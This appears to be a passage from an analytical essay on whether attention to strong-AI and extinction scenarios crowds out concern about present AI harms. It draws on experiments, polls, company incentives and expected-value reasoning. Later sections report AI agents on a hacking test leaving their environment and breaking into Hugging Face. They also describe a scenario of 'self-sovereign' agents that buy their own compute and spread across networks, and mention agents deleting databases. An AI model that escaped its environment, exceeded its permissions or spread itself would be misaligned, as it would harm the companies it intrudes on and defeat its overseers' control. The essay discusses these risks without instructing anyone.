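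O'Donovan and colleagues write that the field of AI safety has put existential and speculative risks first. But when Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed mostly peer-reviewed papers from the field for *AI safety for everyone*, they found a great deal of work on practical problems with current systems, such as making models robust against inputs designed to fool them. However, much research on losing control of AI appears on company websites and blogs, which a review of this kind largely leaves out.

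Strong-AI scenarios were getting more attention by autumn 2026. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, writes that a series of incidents and warnings from researchers pushed the "once-abstract" risk of self-improving AI into the centre of public debate. So *Nature*'s 2023 claim that strong AI gets a large share of attention is probably more accurate now than it was then. But journalists now have events to report as well as predictions, and *Nature*'s editors were not complaining about coverage of real events such as a break-in.

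### Do warnings about extinction crowd out other worries?

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their analysis plans in advance. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

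People who had read about catastrophic risks became more concerned about them, but no less concerned about immediate harms. If a warning about extinction used up a fixed supply of worry, concern about immediate harms should have fallen. Participants as a whole worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks.

The experiments are strong evidence that hearing about extinction does not make ordinary people care less about discrimination or misinformation. They are weaker evidence about editors, officials and foundations, who have to choose which issues to put on a front page or fund, while participants could worry about everything without giving anything up. Participants also read only a few headlines, and years of coverage might slowly change what people think of as an AI problem.

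Other, weaker evidence agrees with the experiments. In an American poll from October 2026, 64% of adults said that AI was developing too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 80% thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. If both figures are 80%, at least 60% of adults must hold both views (80 + 80 − 100). Most people evidently don't treat the two as competing priorities, though the poll can't rule out that even more would have mentioned workers if nobody had talked about losing control.

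The UCL survey provides similar tentative evidence. As critics would expect, researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than those who did not to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5% against 1%). But they were also more likely to name privacy, a typical present harm (5% against 2%), and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%).

Crowding out is more plausible where both concerns draw on a fixed budget. A foundation that pays for ten fellowships on losing control of AI can't spend the same money on ten fellowships about biased hiring software. But this takes money from work on present AI harms only if the donor would otherwise have funded that work, and some donors to AI safety might have given to malaria prevention instead. Legislation can address both concerns, as the European Union's AI Act (2024) does with rules for AI in hiring, credit and policing,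 and for systemic risks from the most capable general-purpose models. The Act doesn't show how much time legislators spent on each, so the critics could still be right that strong-AI scenarios took time away from present harms.

### Who gains from talk of powerful AI

The argument about companies' interests has become more complicated since 2023. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. The Conversation's *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asks whether this was a safety pause or a "strategic retreat". A company that feared losing its lead might well ask all companies to slow down.

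People who take the warnings seriously reply that companies with nothing to fear from regulation would be unlikely to ask for it. Critics can answer that companies risk little by asking if nobody expects the request to succeed. Martin thinks the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely, and the Trump administration opposes one because it fears China would gain an advantage. That fear gives some support to *Nature*'s claim that talk of all-powerful AI spurs nations to compete, although governments had military and economic reasons to race anyway.

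A company can profit from a true warning, as makers of smoke alarms do, so the companies' interests don't show whether the scenarios are realistic or how much attention the risk deserves. Those interests are a good reason to discount what their executives say and to look for evidence from people who would not benefit, but this part of the argument adds less than its prominence suggests.

### Small chances of very large losses

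Supporters of the scenarios also reply that a risk can deserve attention even if it will probably never happen. Most people worry more about everyday illnesses than about pandemics, but governments still pay specialists to watch for new viruses. In its simplest form the reasoning is a multiplication:

Expected benefit of more attention = *p* × *L* × *r*

The expected benefit of extra attention is the chance of the disaster, multiplied by the loss if it happens and the fraction of the risk that the attention would remove. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, the more sceptical group, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. With eight billion lives at stake, that is an expected loss of about 30 million. Work that removed just 1% of the risk would save about 300,000 lives on average. A critic would have to put the chance of extinction a thousand times lower for that figure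 to fall to about 300.

One good objection from critics is that nobody can check the value of *p*, the probability of disaster. If the possible loss is large enough, even a tiny probability gives a large expected loss, so the same method could justify attention to almost any imagined disaster.

They can also question *r*, the amount by which attention reduces the risk. *Nature*'s editors thought that talk of all-powerful machines encourages a race. If they are right, *r* is negative for some kinds of attention. Another newspaper column about extinction may change nothing. An engineer who spends the same hours making it harder for agents to exceed their permissions is more likely to reduce the risk, and would also prevent some ordinary accidents.

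The first answer is a reason to distrust the exact result, but not knowing the probability doesn't make it zero, and 0.38% is far from absurdly small. The objection about *r* is stronger. It suggests that critics are often right about dramatic public talk but wrong if they extend their complaint to technical work on controlling AI.

### Scenarios that now have partial cases

Calling strong-AI scenarios "speculative" is also a weaker objection than it used to be. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic AI researcher's paper about AI that improves AI, explains that academics distrust predictions because the field earned a bad reputation by promising too much. After the "AI winters" that followed, researchers learned to value rigorous results over forecasts. But the paper also argues that AI can already do so much that "not much speculation is needed", and that it is now very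 hard to find a concrete task that researchers are sure AI won't manage soon.

Partial losses of control have now also occurred. In 2023, an AI leaving its test environment and breaking into another company's computers was a standard speculative scenario. OpenAI's agents did this to Hugging Face in 2026, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its work on frontier models.

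Critics reply that a partial example of a scenario can leave out the part that matters. Axios also describes an essay by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, about "self-sovereign" agents that would earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on a hacking test that people had given them. Ball's scenario requires several further steps that nobody has observed, and an agent might fail at any of them. The academic attended a safety meeting in October 2026 where people discussed how to stop an AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes, and that scenario also requires several unobserved steps.

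Critics can still dismiss the most extreme strong-AI scenarios by saying that a necessary step is missing, but they can't dismiss the whole category this way. A few years ago, this objection worked against every story about agents escaping their limits. Now critics have to say which step they think is missing and why it will stay missing, which requires the forecasts about autonomy that they wanted to avoid.

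The incidents also make it harder to separate future risks from present harms. An agent that deletes a customer's database or enters a government system has already done damage, and the company that deployed it is responsible. In the UCL survey, two thirds of respondents wanted the creators of AI systems to answer for what those systems do in the real world. Gebru and Bender could cite such an incident to argue for holding companies to account, while a safety researcher could cite it as a warning about stronger systems. All three would want the company to report it promptly and let outsiders investigate.

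People who believe in a scenario do not always pay attention to it. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, some AI researchers say, when asked, that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, but otherwise seem to live as before. If they mean what they say, they are paying too little attention to strong AI.
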